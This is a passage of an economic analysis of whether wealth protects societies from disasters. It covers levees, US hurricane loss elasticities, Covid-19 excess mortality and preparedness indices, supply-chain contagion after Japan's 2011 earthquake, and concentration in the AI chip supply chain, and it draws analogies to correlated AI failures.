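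The size of the levee effect probably varies widely from place to place. Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation*, simulated households deciding where to live. Population growth and the chance of levee failure strongly influenced the effect in a simple imaginary setting, but households' attitudes to risk mattered more in a simulation of a real coastal community. A levee can also help a district while harming some of its residents. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, levees in one district on the Mississippi River system prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but raised the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

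### Hurricane losses in the United States

A direct challenge to the protective effect of wealth comes from Geiger, Frieler and Levermann (2016), in *High-income does not protect against hurricane losses*. They matched reported losses from American hurricanes between 1963 and 2012 with maps of wind speed, population and income, and then fitted two kinds of equation:

loss ∝ (total GDP affected)^*a* × effect of wind

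loss ∝ (income per person)^*b* × (population affected)^*c* × effect of wind

The exponents are elasticities, so a value above 1 means that losses rise more than proportionally. Geiger and colleagues fitted each equation in eight versions, with different loss records and different treatments of the wind. When they used GDP alone, the average exponent was 0.50, so losses rose much less than proportionally. When they split GDP into population and income per person, the exponents were 0.41 for population and 2.29 for income. By these estimates, doubling the number of people in a storm's path raises losses by a third, while doubling their income makes losses almost five times as large.

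The choice of equation also changes the projected losses. If greenhouse gas emissions are high, the equation that treats income and population as separate variables implies that the median loss per hurricane will nearly triple as a share of national GDP by 2100, while the equation that uses only total GDP implies that the share will fall by more than a third.

Rybski, Prahl and Kropp, three researchers at the same institute in Potsdam, objected in *Comment on 'High-income does not protect against hurricane losses'* (2017) that both equations fit the past about equally well, as Geiger and colleagues had acknowledged. Affected population varied by a factor of about 10,000 between storms, but income varied only about fourfold, which is a weak basis for estimating its exponent. In *Reply to Comment on 'High-income does not protect against hurricane losses'* (2017), Geiger and colleagues conceded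 that they could not choose between the equations on statistical grounds. They preferred the one with separate terms because only that one allows income to be examined directly.

They have a point about the low exponent for GDP, 0.50. It mainly reflects the difference between crowded and empty coasts, because affected GDP varies between storms mostly with how many people live in the storm's path. Geiger and colleagues suggest that cities can protect more people with each levee. A coast that grows richer with the same population wouldn't get that benefit. But American incomes rose steadily over the fifty years of the study, so the exponent of 2.29 for income may include the effects of anything else that made losses grow in that time.

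Bakkensen and Mendelsohn also separated income from population and found exponents above 1 for the United States, but their results for other countries were very different.

| Estimate | Exponent | Damage after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, US, total GDP | 0.50 | 1.4 times as much |
| Geiger and colleagues, US, income per person | 2.29 | 4.9 times as much |
| Bakkensen and Mendelsohn, US, income per person | 1.15 to 1.64 | 2.2 to 3.1 times as much |
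| Bakkensen and Mendelsohn, other OECD countries | −0.62 to −0.46 | 27% to 35% less |
| Bakkensen and Mendelsohn, non-OECD countries | 0.23 to 0.29 | about 1.2 times as much |

The negative estimates for other OECD countries do not differ significantly from zero, and Bakkensen and Mendelsohn's estimates for the United States do not differ significantly from 1. A cautious reading is that American damage has grown roughly in line with income, while damage in other rich countries has grown more slowly or not at all.

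A longer record fits this reading. *Quantile and Log-Quantile Least Squares for Robust-Efficient Fitting and Validation* (2026) describes how Muller and colleagues adjusted losses from the most damaging American hurricanes between 1900 and 2022 for inflation, wealth per person and coastal population. The adjusted losses showed no obvious trend. If Americans had become much better at protecting property, these losses should have fallen, unless the storms grew worse. The adjustment could also hide a strong effect of income if a weak effect of population offset it.

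The United States is therefore an outlier. It received 4% of the world's cyclone landfalls in Bakkensen and Mendelsohn's data but suffered 60% of the damage. In the published version of their study, *Risk and adaptation* (2016), they estimate that the US damage function is 14 times as high as that of other OECD countries. They suggest that federal flood insurance, the regulation of wind insurance and the expectation of disaster aid may explain this, since people who expect others to pay have less reason to build elsewhere or more sturdily. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the insurance and aid that help people recover from storms also encourage them to put more property where storms hit.

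### How the pattern could carry over to AI

Hallegatte's argument applies to any productive activity that risks large losses, if protection costs money and people take more risk when they feel safer. AI plausibly meets these conditions. But this is an analogy from flood and hurricane studies, which contain no data on AI. Nobody has yet measured whether better safeguards make AI failures rarer but larger.

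Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, with an employee approving every payment at first. The company then installs a monitoring system that makes a serious breakdown one-tenth as likely. Because the agent then works well for a year, the company lets it handle twenty times as much money. If a breakdown costs a fixed share of that money, each one now costs twenty times as much, and the average loss has doubled. Like the town behind the dike, the company may still profit.

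Hallegatte's distinction between spreading out and crowding in may also apply to AI. Human review resembles protection in Florida, because twice as many decisions need about twice as many reviewers. Testing a model before release is more like the sea wall around Manhattan, since the test costs about the same whether a hundred companies use the model or a million. As more companies adopt the model, more thorough testing becomes worth paying for, and failures become rarer. But each failure would affect more companies, as with other shared software.

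The analogy is too optimistic for several reasons. Wide use of an AI model can itself raise the hazard by attracting criminals who look for its weaknesses, unlike building on a flood plain. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of records, which don't exist for a new AI model. The planner in Hallegatte's model pays for the defences and the damage, whereas an AI developer pays for the testing and its customers may bear much of the loss. The basic model also assumes that losses can be shared, which correlated failures would make harder.

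The speed of AI adoption could help or harm resilience. A city takes decades to build up the land behind a levee, but a company can hand its accounts to an AI agent in a few weeks, possibly long before anyone has seen a serious failure. The company can also stop using the agent faster than a city can move, if it has kept another way to do the work.

Rare failures also give people fewer chances to learn. In *The Return of Adaptation to Extreme Weather*, Hong, Ng and Xu (2025) modelled how countries respond to cyclones and heatwaves. Unexpected events lead households and firms to adapt, which reduces the damage from later ones. Hong, Ng and Xu estimate that without this adaptation, average national income in 2019 would have been several percent lower. A safeguard that stops small AI failures removes some chances to learn from them, unless companies record and study the failures it catches.

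American flood-plain rules appear to have limited exposure to floods by slowing building in dangerous places. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on how much money or equipment a single system may control, which a company would keep in place even after a long run without failures. Such limits can also slow growth, because in Hallegatte's model the risk-taking that makes disasters larger also helps the economy grow.

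## Covid-19 and the limits of wealth in a worldwide shock

A country hit by an earthquake or a hurricane can usually get help from places that escaped it. Covid-19 left very few such places. The virus was new, it spread across most of the world within about three months, and governments everywhere soon wanted the same masks, tests and hospital equipment. The pandemic is therefore a better guide than storms or floods to correlated losses, like those in the example of the ten regions that fail together.

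Covid-19 is also the closest precedent for a pandemic caused with the help of AI. Boyd, Baker and colleagues warn in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) that progress in AI could make it easier to create engineered pathogens. An engineered virus might spread faster or kill more people than Covid-19, but countries would probably respond with much the same hospitals, supply chains and governments.

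### Why reported deaths mislead

By the end of 2021, countries had reported 5.42 million deaths from Covid-19 to the World Health Organization (WHO). In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated that 14.83 million more people had died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times. This excess mortality includes undiagnosed Covid deaths and deaths from other causes that occurred because the pandemic disrupted health care.

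Reported deaths make well-run countries look worse, because those countries miss fewer deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that countries with more effective governments had more complete records.

Age distorts the comparison even more. According to one estimate cited in *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography*, the virus killed 0.001% of infected five-year-olds and 8.4% of infected 80-year-olds. In *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities*, Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020) calculated what share of infected people would die in each world region if only age, sex and existing illnesses mattered. Their predictions ranged from 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. A rich country could therefore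 treat its patients much better than a poor one and still see a larger share of them die.

One partial remedy is to divide excess deaths by the number of deaths expected in normal times. Germany and Iran each had about 83 million people in 2019, but almost 2.5 times as many people died in Germany as in Iran that year because Germany's population is older. An extra 100,000 deaths would be the same number per person in both countries, but would raise total deaths by a much larger percentage in Iran.

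Researchers have to estimate excess mortality where death records are missing. The WHO team had monthly death records for only 6 of the 47 countries in its Africa region. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, put total excess deaths worldwide for the same two years at 18.2 million in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*. Some findings about wealth and preparedness depend on which estimates a researcher uses.

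### Income and excess deaths

Among countries with good records, richer ones tended to have lower excess mortality after adjusting for age. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) covers 32 mostly rich countries from 2020 to 2022. It adjusts for age by applying each country's death rates by age group to one standard European population. The rank correlation between adjusted excess mortality and GDP per person was −0.69, where −1 would mean that every richer country had lower excess mortality than every poorer one.

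The benefit was concentrated in countries below the median income of about $47,000 per person. Above that, the relationship flattened and perhaps reversed slightly. The flattening resembles the levelling-off in deaths from natural disasters. Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia had low incomes and high excess mortality, but the United States also had quite high excess mortality despite an income well above the median.

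*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a wider comparison of advanced and emerging economies among 59 countries. Emerging economies had higher excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, and the two groups converged from 2022. When Jang and colleagues subtracted officially reported Covid deaths from excess deaths, the remainder was close to zero in advanced economies, but in the median emerging economy it was about 10% of normal mortality in each of the first two years. They attribute this remainder to disrupted health care, though some of it must also be unrecorded Covid deaths.

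The evidence on the poorest countries is much weaker. Using data from the IHME-led Global Burden of Disease study, Boyd and colleagues report age-standardized excess mortality of 312 per 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 28 in high-income countries. Critics cited by Madden consider IHME's African estimates too high. The WHO team estimated that deaths rose only 8% above normal in its Africa region, compared with 17% in Europe and 22% in the Americas. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but they give such different impressions of Africa that neither is enough to establish how much poverty added to the death toll there.

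Individual countries also did much better or worse than their incomes would suggest. *From disease- to people-centred pandemic management* provides the figures below, which use the WHO estimates of excess deaths.

| Country | GDP per person, 2021 | Vaccine uptake, December 2021 | Excess deaths, 2020–21, as % of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | $2,082 | 11% | 2% |
| Mongolia | $4,566 | 67% | 0% |
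| Peru | $6,622 | 73% | 97% |
| South Africa | $7,055 | 32% | 23% |
| Japan | $39,313 | 82% | −1% |
| United Kingdom | $46,510 | 77% | 12% |
| United States | $70,249 | 74% | 15% |

Peru was somewhat richer than Mongolia and had vaccinated slightly more of its people by the end of 2021. Yet deaths in Peru nearly doubled, while deaths in Mongolia stayed at their normal level. According to Boyd and colleagues, Mongolia kept its strictest border controls for 406 days and quarantined arrivals in dedicated facilities.

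### Preparedness scores

If growth protects people by paying for laboratories, hospitals and emergency plans, countries with more of these should have lost fewer lives to Covid-19. The Global Health Security Index, published a few months before the pandemic, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and the United States scored highest.

The index performed poorly in early tests. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that higher scores at first correlated with higher death rates (+0.52) among major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed to −0.55.

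Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tested the index on 183 countries while correcting for both under-counting and age. For each country they calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US Covid death rate at age *i* × population at age *i*)

The denominator is the number of people who would have died if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate. The correlation between the index and excess mortality was +0.11 before this age adjustment, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −0.39 after it. Among countries with the same income, an index score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

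That result came from IHME's estimates of excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the WHO and *The Economist* instead, the coefficient changed from −0.21 to +0.07 and +0.01, and the association disappeared. Madden's comparison of four sets of estimates gives some reason to trust the null result more. For the ten countries in the sample with the most excess deaths, IHME's estimates were the highest in nine cases, while the other three sets were close together.

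Only one part of the index, the risk environment, predicted lower mortality in all three sets. It covers factors including government effectiveness, social inclusion and infrastructure. Jang and colleagues found that the link between the overall score and deaths in 2020 and 2021 was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. A high score may therefore indicate mainly that a country is rich and stable.

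The American response to Covid-19 shows how equipment and plans can go to waste. Ledesma and colleagues rank the United States only 41st of 57 high-income countries on their mortality ratio. They blame differing state strategies, early rules that delayed the use of diagnostic equipment, and contradictory public messages.

### Trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) is the most detailed search for what did protect countries. It covers 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, and analyzes how many people caught the virus separately from what share of those infected died. This helps to distinguish success in stopping the spread from success in treating patients.

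The researchers first estimated what each outcome would have been if countries had been alike in conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as age, altitude, season and income. They then tested whether the remaining differences were associated with preparedness, health care, politics or trust. Age accounted for 47% of the variation in the share of infected people who died, and GDP per person for only 3%. GDP per person accounted for 4% of the variation in infections, and most of that variation remained unexplained.

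Countries where more people agreed that most people can be trusted had fewer infections, and so did countries with more trust in government and less corruption. If the relationship is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13%. The preparedness indices and the measures of health-care capacity did not predict better outcomes.

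A plausible reason is that people accept restrictions more readily when they believe others will follow them too. Consistent with this, trusting societies vaccinated more of their people, at least among the richer countries where doses were available. Trust was unrelated to the share of infected people who died, as one would expect if trust changes behaviour but does little for patients already in hospital.

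The 40% figure is a rough guide at best. It comes from comparing whole countries, so something else that trusting societies share may explain it, and the infection numbers are IHME estimates. Still, it suggests that trust offers protection, and a government cannot order people to trust each other when an outbreak begins. AI-driven growth would not necessarily build that trust, and could weaken it if the gains went to a few people, since Bollyky and colleagues found that trust between people was lower in more unequal countries. However, neither they nor Madden found that inequality itself significantly predicted worse outcomes.

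### Older and more connected

Those who think wealth protects societies can object that rich countries started at a disadvantage, because their people are older and their airports and business links brought the virus in early. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that high-income and upper-middle-income countries had 48% of the world's population but 53% of its Covid deaths, despite getting far more vaccine.

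Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) tested this objection in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, using data from the first wave in 85 countries. They measured severity as patients' death rate divided by their recovery rate, a ratio that does not depend on how fast the virus spreads. In simple comparisons, better-prepared countries had more severe epidemics. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for age and how early the epidemic began, using statistical methods that can handle many overlapping causes.

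The objection is therefore largely right about why rich countries looked worse. But that doesn't show that wealth protected them, and Markovic and colleagues did not find that preparedness made the first wave less severe.

Comparing people of the same age is a fairer way to test whether wealth protected them. *The differential impact of pediatric COVID-19* covers reports on children and teenagers up to December 2020, before vaccines could have made a difference. Covid-19 killed 2.77 per million of them in low- and middle-income countries and 1.32 per million in high-income ones. Those in high-income countries were almost 13 times as likely to enter intensive care. Missing records in poorer countries could exaggerate the gap in intensive care but would hide part of the gap in deaths. Better hospitals in richer countries probably saved lives from the start of the pandemic.

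Age and international travel cannot explain the differences in deaths among rich countries. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world and busy international airports, yet it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

Some places limited deaths by cutting their connections to the rest of the world. Boyd and colleagues identify five that tried to keep out or eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Their average excess mortality was slightly below zero, compared with 167 per 100,000 elsewhere. Islands had about a third of the excess mortality of other places, and it was lower on islands that kept their borders closed for longer. Good government may explain part of this. Among the 19 islands with corruption data, the length of the closure no longer had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for corruption.

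Treating age and connections as handicaps also overlooks their link to wealth. People in rich countries live long partly because of wealth, and trade and travel help to produce that wealth. In the loss formula, growth had raised exposure. Adjusting for age and connections shows how well a rich country protects a person of a given age, but it removes the extra exposure that people in rich countries actually had during the pandemic.

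### What money bought and when

Wealth helped most after the first months. Rich countries had ordered vaccines in advance and received most of the early doses, which is why uptake in December 2021 was about 77% in the United Kingdom and 11% in Kenya. Jang and colleagues found that the gap in excess mortality between advanced and emerging economies was widest in 2021, when access to vaccines differed most. This timing is consistent with a benefit from vaccines, but 2021 also brought new variants and, in India, one of the deadliest waves of the pandemic.

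Rich governments could also replace lost incomes. The relief act that the United States passed in March 2020 cost about $2 trillion, or a tenth of a year's output. Poorer governments could not borrow nearly as much relative to the size of their economies. Many office workers in rich countries kept their salaries by working from home, which a street vendor or a farm labourer could not do. Income support and remote work acted as buffers that let people stay at home without going hungry, though neither stopped the virus directly.

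Wealth helped much less in the first weeks. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh recalls that by early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment, testing capacity and plans for a surge of patients. They could have afforded all of these beforehand. They knew the risk from earlier outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola, but reserves cost money every year and may never be needed.

### When every buyer needs the same thing

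Hospitals kept small stocks of masks and gowns because storage is expensive and suppliers normally delivered within days. This works well when one hospital runs short, since the supplier can send it goods that others don't need, but it failed during Covid-19 because all the hospitals ran short at once.

Suppose the world's factories can make 100 million masks a week and hospitals suddenly need 500 million. Until someone builds more machines, four out of five of the masks that hospitals need will not exist at any price. If countries spend fixed budgets on masks and the price adjusts until the supply runs out, each country receives

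masks received = 100 million × its own budget ÷ all countries' budgets combined

In the short run, the number of masks a country can buy depends on how rich it is relative to the other buyers. A small country that doubles its budget gets almost twice as many masks, which leaves fewer for the others. If every country doubles its budget, the price doubles and each country gets the same number as before.

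Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret because part of rich countries' advantage in 2021 came from getting vaccines before others, and growth that made every country richer would not let them all go first. Other benefits of wealth do not depend on being richer than other countries. Rich societies paid for much of the research that produced vaccines within a year, and people everywhere could eventually use the results. Higher prices also lead companies to build new factories, so shortages ease over months.

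Export bans made wealth less of an advantage. In March 2020 Germany banned most exports of protective equipment and France requisitioned masks, while Italy was desperate for supplies. A year later India, one of the largest vaccine producers, held back exports as infections surged at home. The WHO team estimates that India had 4.74 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, nearly a third of the world total. A government facing such a surge has strong reasons to keep its doses, however much foreign buyers offer.

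Some cooperation continued. Ledesma and colleagues note that European Union countries took in patients from overwhelmed neighbours and kept borders open to health workers. Countries could help each other because the waves did not peak everywhere in the same week, and a faster shock would make such help harder to give.

The same limit could apply to an AI-caused shock. If a fault disabled an AI system that thousands of companies used, they would all need the same few specialists at once. Companies that offered higher fees would get help sooner, but there would be no more specialists that week. A country can avoid such a shortage only by paying for spare capacity in advance. Taiwan made its own masks during the pandemic, so it did not have to rely on foreign sellers.

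## The 2011 earthquake in Japan and failures that spread through supply chains

A disaster can reduce production far beyond the places it damages, because companies depend on distant suppliers. This dependence comes from specialization, which is also one of the main sources of wealth. A company that makes only engines learns to make them better and more cheaply than an aircraft builder could, but the aircraft builder can't finish a plane when the engine factory stops. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) gives the example of the Trent 900, an engine that Rolls-Royce designed for the Airbus A380 and that Airbus could not have bought off the shelf.

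Losing a supplier stops production only if the buyer can't find another, and replacements are harder to find for more specialized inputs, as *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) points out. In March 2000, a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant cut off components that Ericsson needed for its phones. Ericsson lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants.

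### Tracing the damage in Japan

The earthquake of 11 March 2011, the largest in Japan's recorded history, caused a tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima. Almost 20,000 people died. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points, which on its own would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points, but national growth fell by about 0.4 points.

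Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, tested whether supply chains spread the damage. They used data from Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit reporting agency to which Japanese firms report their sales and up to 24 suppliers and 24 customers. Large firms can have more partners than this limit allows, but the researchers could find more of them through the partners' own lists. They had three years of sales figures for about 750,000 firms. The average firm had five suppliers, but the 100 firms with the most suppliers had more than 4,000 each.

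The researchers then identified 20,861 firms with headquarters in the 41 municipalities that the government had designated as badly damaged or evacuated. They counted direct customers of these firms as one link away from the disaster, customers of those customers as two links away, and so on, and they counted suppliers the same way. They left out every other firm in the four prefectures, since broken roads or power cuts could have harmed those firms directly. They compared the sales growth of firms one to four links away with that of firms at least five links away.

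| Links from the disaster area | Effect on customers' sales growth | Effect on suppliers' sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.8 points | −3.1 points |
| 2 | −2.8 points | −2.1 points |
| 4 | −2.1 points | −1.0 points |

Customers lost sales because they could not get parts, and suppliers lost sales because their buyers had stopped ordering. In the year before the earthquake, these firms had grown about as fast as the comparison group.

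Carvalho and colleagues also checked other explanations. Power shortages could not account for the pattern, because it also appeared in western Japan, which has a separate electricity grid and kept its supply. Among firms with a single site, the effect one link away was smaller, at 2.3 points, but still clear, so factories that affected firms owned in the disaster area could not fully explain it. When the researchers replaced the real supply links with random ones, the effect almost disappeared. However, the estimates are differences between groups, so they would overstate the losses if distant firms gained orders that disrupted firms could not fill.

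To estimate the cost to the whole economy, the researchers modeled the network and assumed that the disaster destroyed 32.5% of the capital of firms in the area. In the model, Japan's growth fell by 0.47 percentage points the following year, a large loss for a country whose growth had averaged 0.6% a year over the previous decade. When the researchers removed all links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, the loss was only 0.21 points. The links therefore more than doubled the damage. But this calculation leaves out what the links contribute in ordinary years, so it doesn't show that Japan would be better off without them.

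Carvalho and colleagues also modelled an earthquake in the Tokai region, the centre of Japanese manufacturing. In the most severe scenario, growth falls by 2.17 percentage points. They attribute the larger loss to the region's central place in supply chains. However, the number of firms hit and the loss are both about 4.6 times as large as in the 2011 disaster, so the number of firms could explain most of the difference.

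Such damage can also cross borders. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) simulated how the shaking of 2011 would affect the car industry's supply network of the early 2020s. The simulated disruption reached 1,253 firms outside the earthquake region, and disrupted firms were in 31 countries.

### One supplier with many buyers

Economists long assumed that accidents at single firms or industries hardly matter to a whole economy, because bad luck in one place offsets good luck in another. If *n* industries of equal size have independent ups and downs with a standard deviation of σ, then

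standard deviation of total output = σ/√*n*

With swings of 10% in each of 100 industries, total output varies by only 1%. With 10,000 industries, it varies by 0.1%.

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) proved that this reasoning fails when many industries share a supplier. If a 10% fall in one supplier's production cuts every other industry's output by 5%, the economy loses about 5% whether it has a hundred industries or ten thousand.

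Acemoglu and colleagues found that the American economy is closer to this case than to one in which every industry is equally important. They examined trade between 474 industries in 1997 and included indirect links, since a company with few customers can still be critical if those customers supply everyone else. If the pattern they found also holds at finer levels of detail, dividing the economy into a hundred times as many industries would at most halve the swings, whereas the usual formula gives a tenfold reduction.

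The chief executive of Ford relied on the same logic in 2008 when he asked the US Senate to rescue his rivals, General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared many suppliers, and he warned that the collapse of either rival could disrupt Ford's production within days.

### Dense links between banks

When everyone in an economy trades with many partners, each partner bears only a small part of any loss. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that this makes a banking system safer when losses are small, but not when they are large.

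A simplified example shows why. Ten banks can each absorb a loss of 10 before they fail. One bank collapses and leaves its lenders with a total loss of 63. If it borrowed equally from the other nine, each loses 7 and survives. If each bank instead borrowed from only one other, so that the loans form a ring, the collapsed bank's lender absorbs 10, fails and passes on a loss of 53. Six banks, including that lender, fail in turn before the remaining loss of 3 reaches a bank that can absorb it.

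If the original loss is 180, sharing it equally costs each of the nine banks 20, and they all fail. Two separate groups of five would do better, because the loss could not reach the second group.

| Pattern of loans | Further failures after a loss of 63 | Further failures after a loss of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends to every other | 0 | 9 |
| A ring | 6 | 9 |
| Two separate groups of five | 4 | 4 |

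The result depends on banks either paying their debts or defaulting. Many supply shortages have more gradual effects, since a bakery with 5% less flour can still bake almost as much bread. Acemoglu and colleagues note that in models of such production, the size of the economy's swings depends on how unequal the suppliers are in importance, not on the number of links. But a carmaker that lacks one essential chip can't finish any cars, so it is more like a bank.

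### A product with ten inputs

Suppose a product needs ten inputs, and each is available 99% of the time. If the shortages are independent, the manufacturer can make the product only when it has all ten, which happens with probability

0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%

The manufacturer therefore can't produce almost 10% of the time, although each supplier fails only 1% of the time.

If it has two independent suppliers for each input, an input is missing only when both fail, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The product is then available with probability

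(1 − 0.01²)¹⁰ = 99.9%

Having a second supplier for each input reduces lost production from about 35 days a year to less than half a day. But if half of each supplier's failures came from a cause that also stopped the other supplier of that input, such as a breakdown at a shared power station, the lost production would be about 18 days a year.

### Sudden collapse in long supply chains

The suppliers in this example also need inputs, and so do their suppliers. Elliott and colleagues studied what happens when such chains are long. In their model, each firm needs *m* inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. A supply relationship works with probability *x*, and a supplier is able to produce with probability *r*. One supplier therefore delivers with probability *xr*, all *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)ⁿ, and

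probability that the firm can produce = (1 − (1 − *xr*)ⁿ)ᵐ

The calculation starts with basic goods that are always available, so *r* is 1. The result for the first level of firms becomes *r* for the second, and so on up the chain. The table shows the results when firms need two inputs and have two possible suppliers for each.

| Chance that a supply relationship works | Production after ten levels | Production in an endless chain |
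|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 80% | 42% | 0% |
| 75% | less than 0.1% | 0% |

Production falls by about a tenth when relationships weaken from 90% to 85%, and almost stops when they weaken further to 75%. The threshold in an endless chain is 84.4%. Even a chain of ten levels still works fairly well just below that threshold, so the collapse in a real network would be steep but less sudden than in an endless chain. Ten levels is a realistic length. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota tried to map everything it bought directly or indirectly. The map reached the tenth level and 400,000 items, and it was still incomplete.

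Ordinary problems such as a shortage of credit, crowded ports or a backlog in the courts that enforce contracts could slightly weaken all supply relationships at once. The model assumes that firms can't immediately find new suppliers or strengthen their relationships, and Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that this takes several quarters. Large stocks of parts would delay a collapse, but firms seldom hold enough to avoid disruption.

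Economic growth can make a supply network more or less prone to collapse. If production becomes more profitable, firms have more reason to spend money keeping it going. Elliott and colleagues found that networks of intermediate productivity end up at the edge of collapse, while highly productive ones stay well away from it. But growth also tends to bring more complicated products. In the model, needing three inputs instead of two raises the threshold from 84% to 90%. With two inputs, adding a third possible supplier for each lowers it to about 65%, so extra suppliers can more than make up for the added complexity, if firms pay for them.

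### Why firms buy too few backups

Firms often won't pay for enough backups, because much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a parts maker has a 1% chance each year of a stoppage that would cost it $2 million and its customers $20 million. A second production line would cut the chance to 0.01% and cost $100,000 a year. The line would save the parts maker only about $20,000 a year on average, so the firm would lose money by building it. Yet the line would save the parts maker and its customers together about $218,000 a year, more than twice its cost.

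The customers could offer to pay, but if there are a hundred of them, each gains only about $2,000 a year and would prefer the others to pay. They may also be unable to check what they are buying. Much of what makes a supplier reliable is visiting factories, questioning odd orders and building trust, which are hard to specify in a contract. *Are Supply Networks Efficiently Resilient?* (Capponi, Du and Stiglitz, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a model where suppliers have market power and can't insure against every event. The suppliers invest too little in spare capacity, and their customers bear the cost.

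Firms also have less reason to invest in backups when other firms are reliable. A firm with two dependable suppliers gains little from strengthening its relationship with either. If all firms reason this way, the network can end up on the edge of collapse. Elliott and colleagues show that a planner who counted everyone's losses would never choose that position, because spending a little more would prevent enormous damage.

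Higher incomes make backups more affordable but don't change who benefits from them. A government can change that by paying for spare capacity or requiring important suppliers to hold reserves.

### The supply chain for AI chips

AI-driven growth depends on one of the most specialized supply chains in the world. An AI accelerator, the type of chip that trains and runs large AI models, needs an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory and a package that joins the two closely. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors and does much of the packaging. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the memory. TSMC relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. This supply chain resembles the network with one supplier and many buyers, since competing AI companies need many of the same factories.

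This concentration has made the chip makers' home economies richer. According to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found in October 2026 that AI investment was helping a handful of chip-making economies while the war in the Middle East hurt many energy importers. The boom also exposes Taiwan to risk. In Taipei Times' *Taiwan should diversify* (2026), Glenn Tiffert, a researcher at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, advises Taiwan to avoid depending too much on chips and to expand production with partners abroad.

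An earthquake, a blockade or a power failure could interrupt chip production in Taiwan. Pat Gelsinger, a former head of the American chip maker Intel, warned in 2026 that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry rejected the warning and said Taiwan's supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Both sides have interests at stake, since Intel competes with TSMC and the ministry wants foreign customers to keep buying from Taiwan.

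The harm from an interruption in chip deliveries would depend heavily on how long it lasted, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators, retires 10% of them each year and plans to expand to 200,000 within a year. If deliveries stop for the whole year, it ends up with 90,000. Its existing services lose a tenth of their computing power, which it can partly offset with more efficient software. But it has less than half the computing power it planned for, and investors who had counted on the expansion could lose a lot of money. An interruption would hurt growth much sooner than it hurt the hospitals and banks that already use AI.

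AI-driven growth would increase how much an earthquake in Taiwan could destroy, even though AI would not have caused the earthquake. The same supply-chain links could also spread an AI-caused shock. If an AI system that schedules production at a memory factory failed badly enough to stop the factory, customers would lose their supply just as they would after a fire.

New factories in other countries add little resilience unless they cover every step. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, but the first ones had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. If the processor, memory and packaging are each independently available 99% of the time, the finished accelerator is available 97% of the time. A second, independent source of processors raises this only to 98%, because memory and packaging can still fail, while second sources for all three would raise it to 99.97%. Location also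 matters, because a second factory in Taiwan protects buyers against a fire in the first but not against a blockade of the island.

### How firms and countries adapt

Firms can often find substitutes, so damage in supply chains is usually temporary. Japan's industrial production was 13.4% lower in April 2011, but within a year it was growing as fast as before the earthquake. In an earlier version of their study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading relationships.

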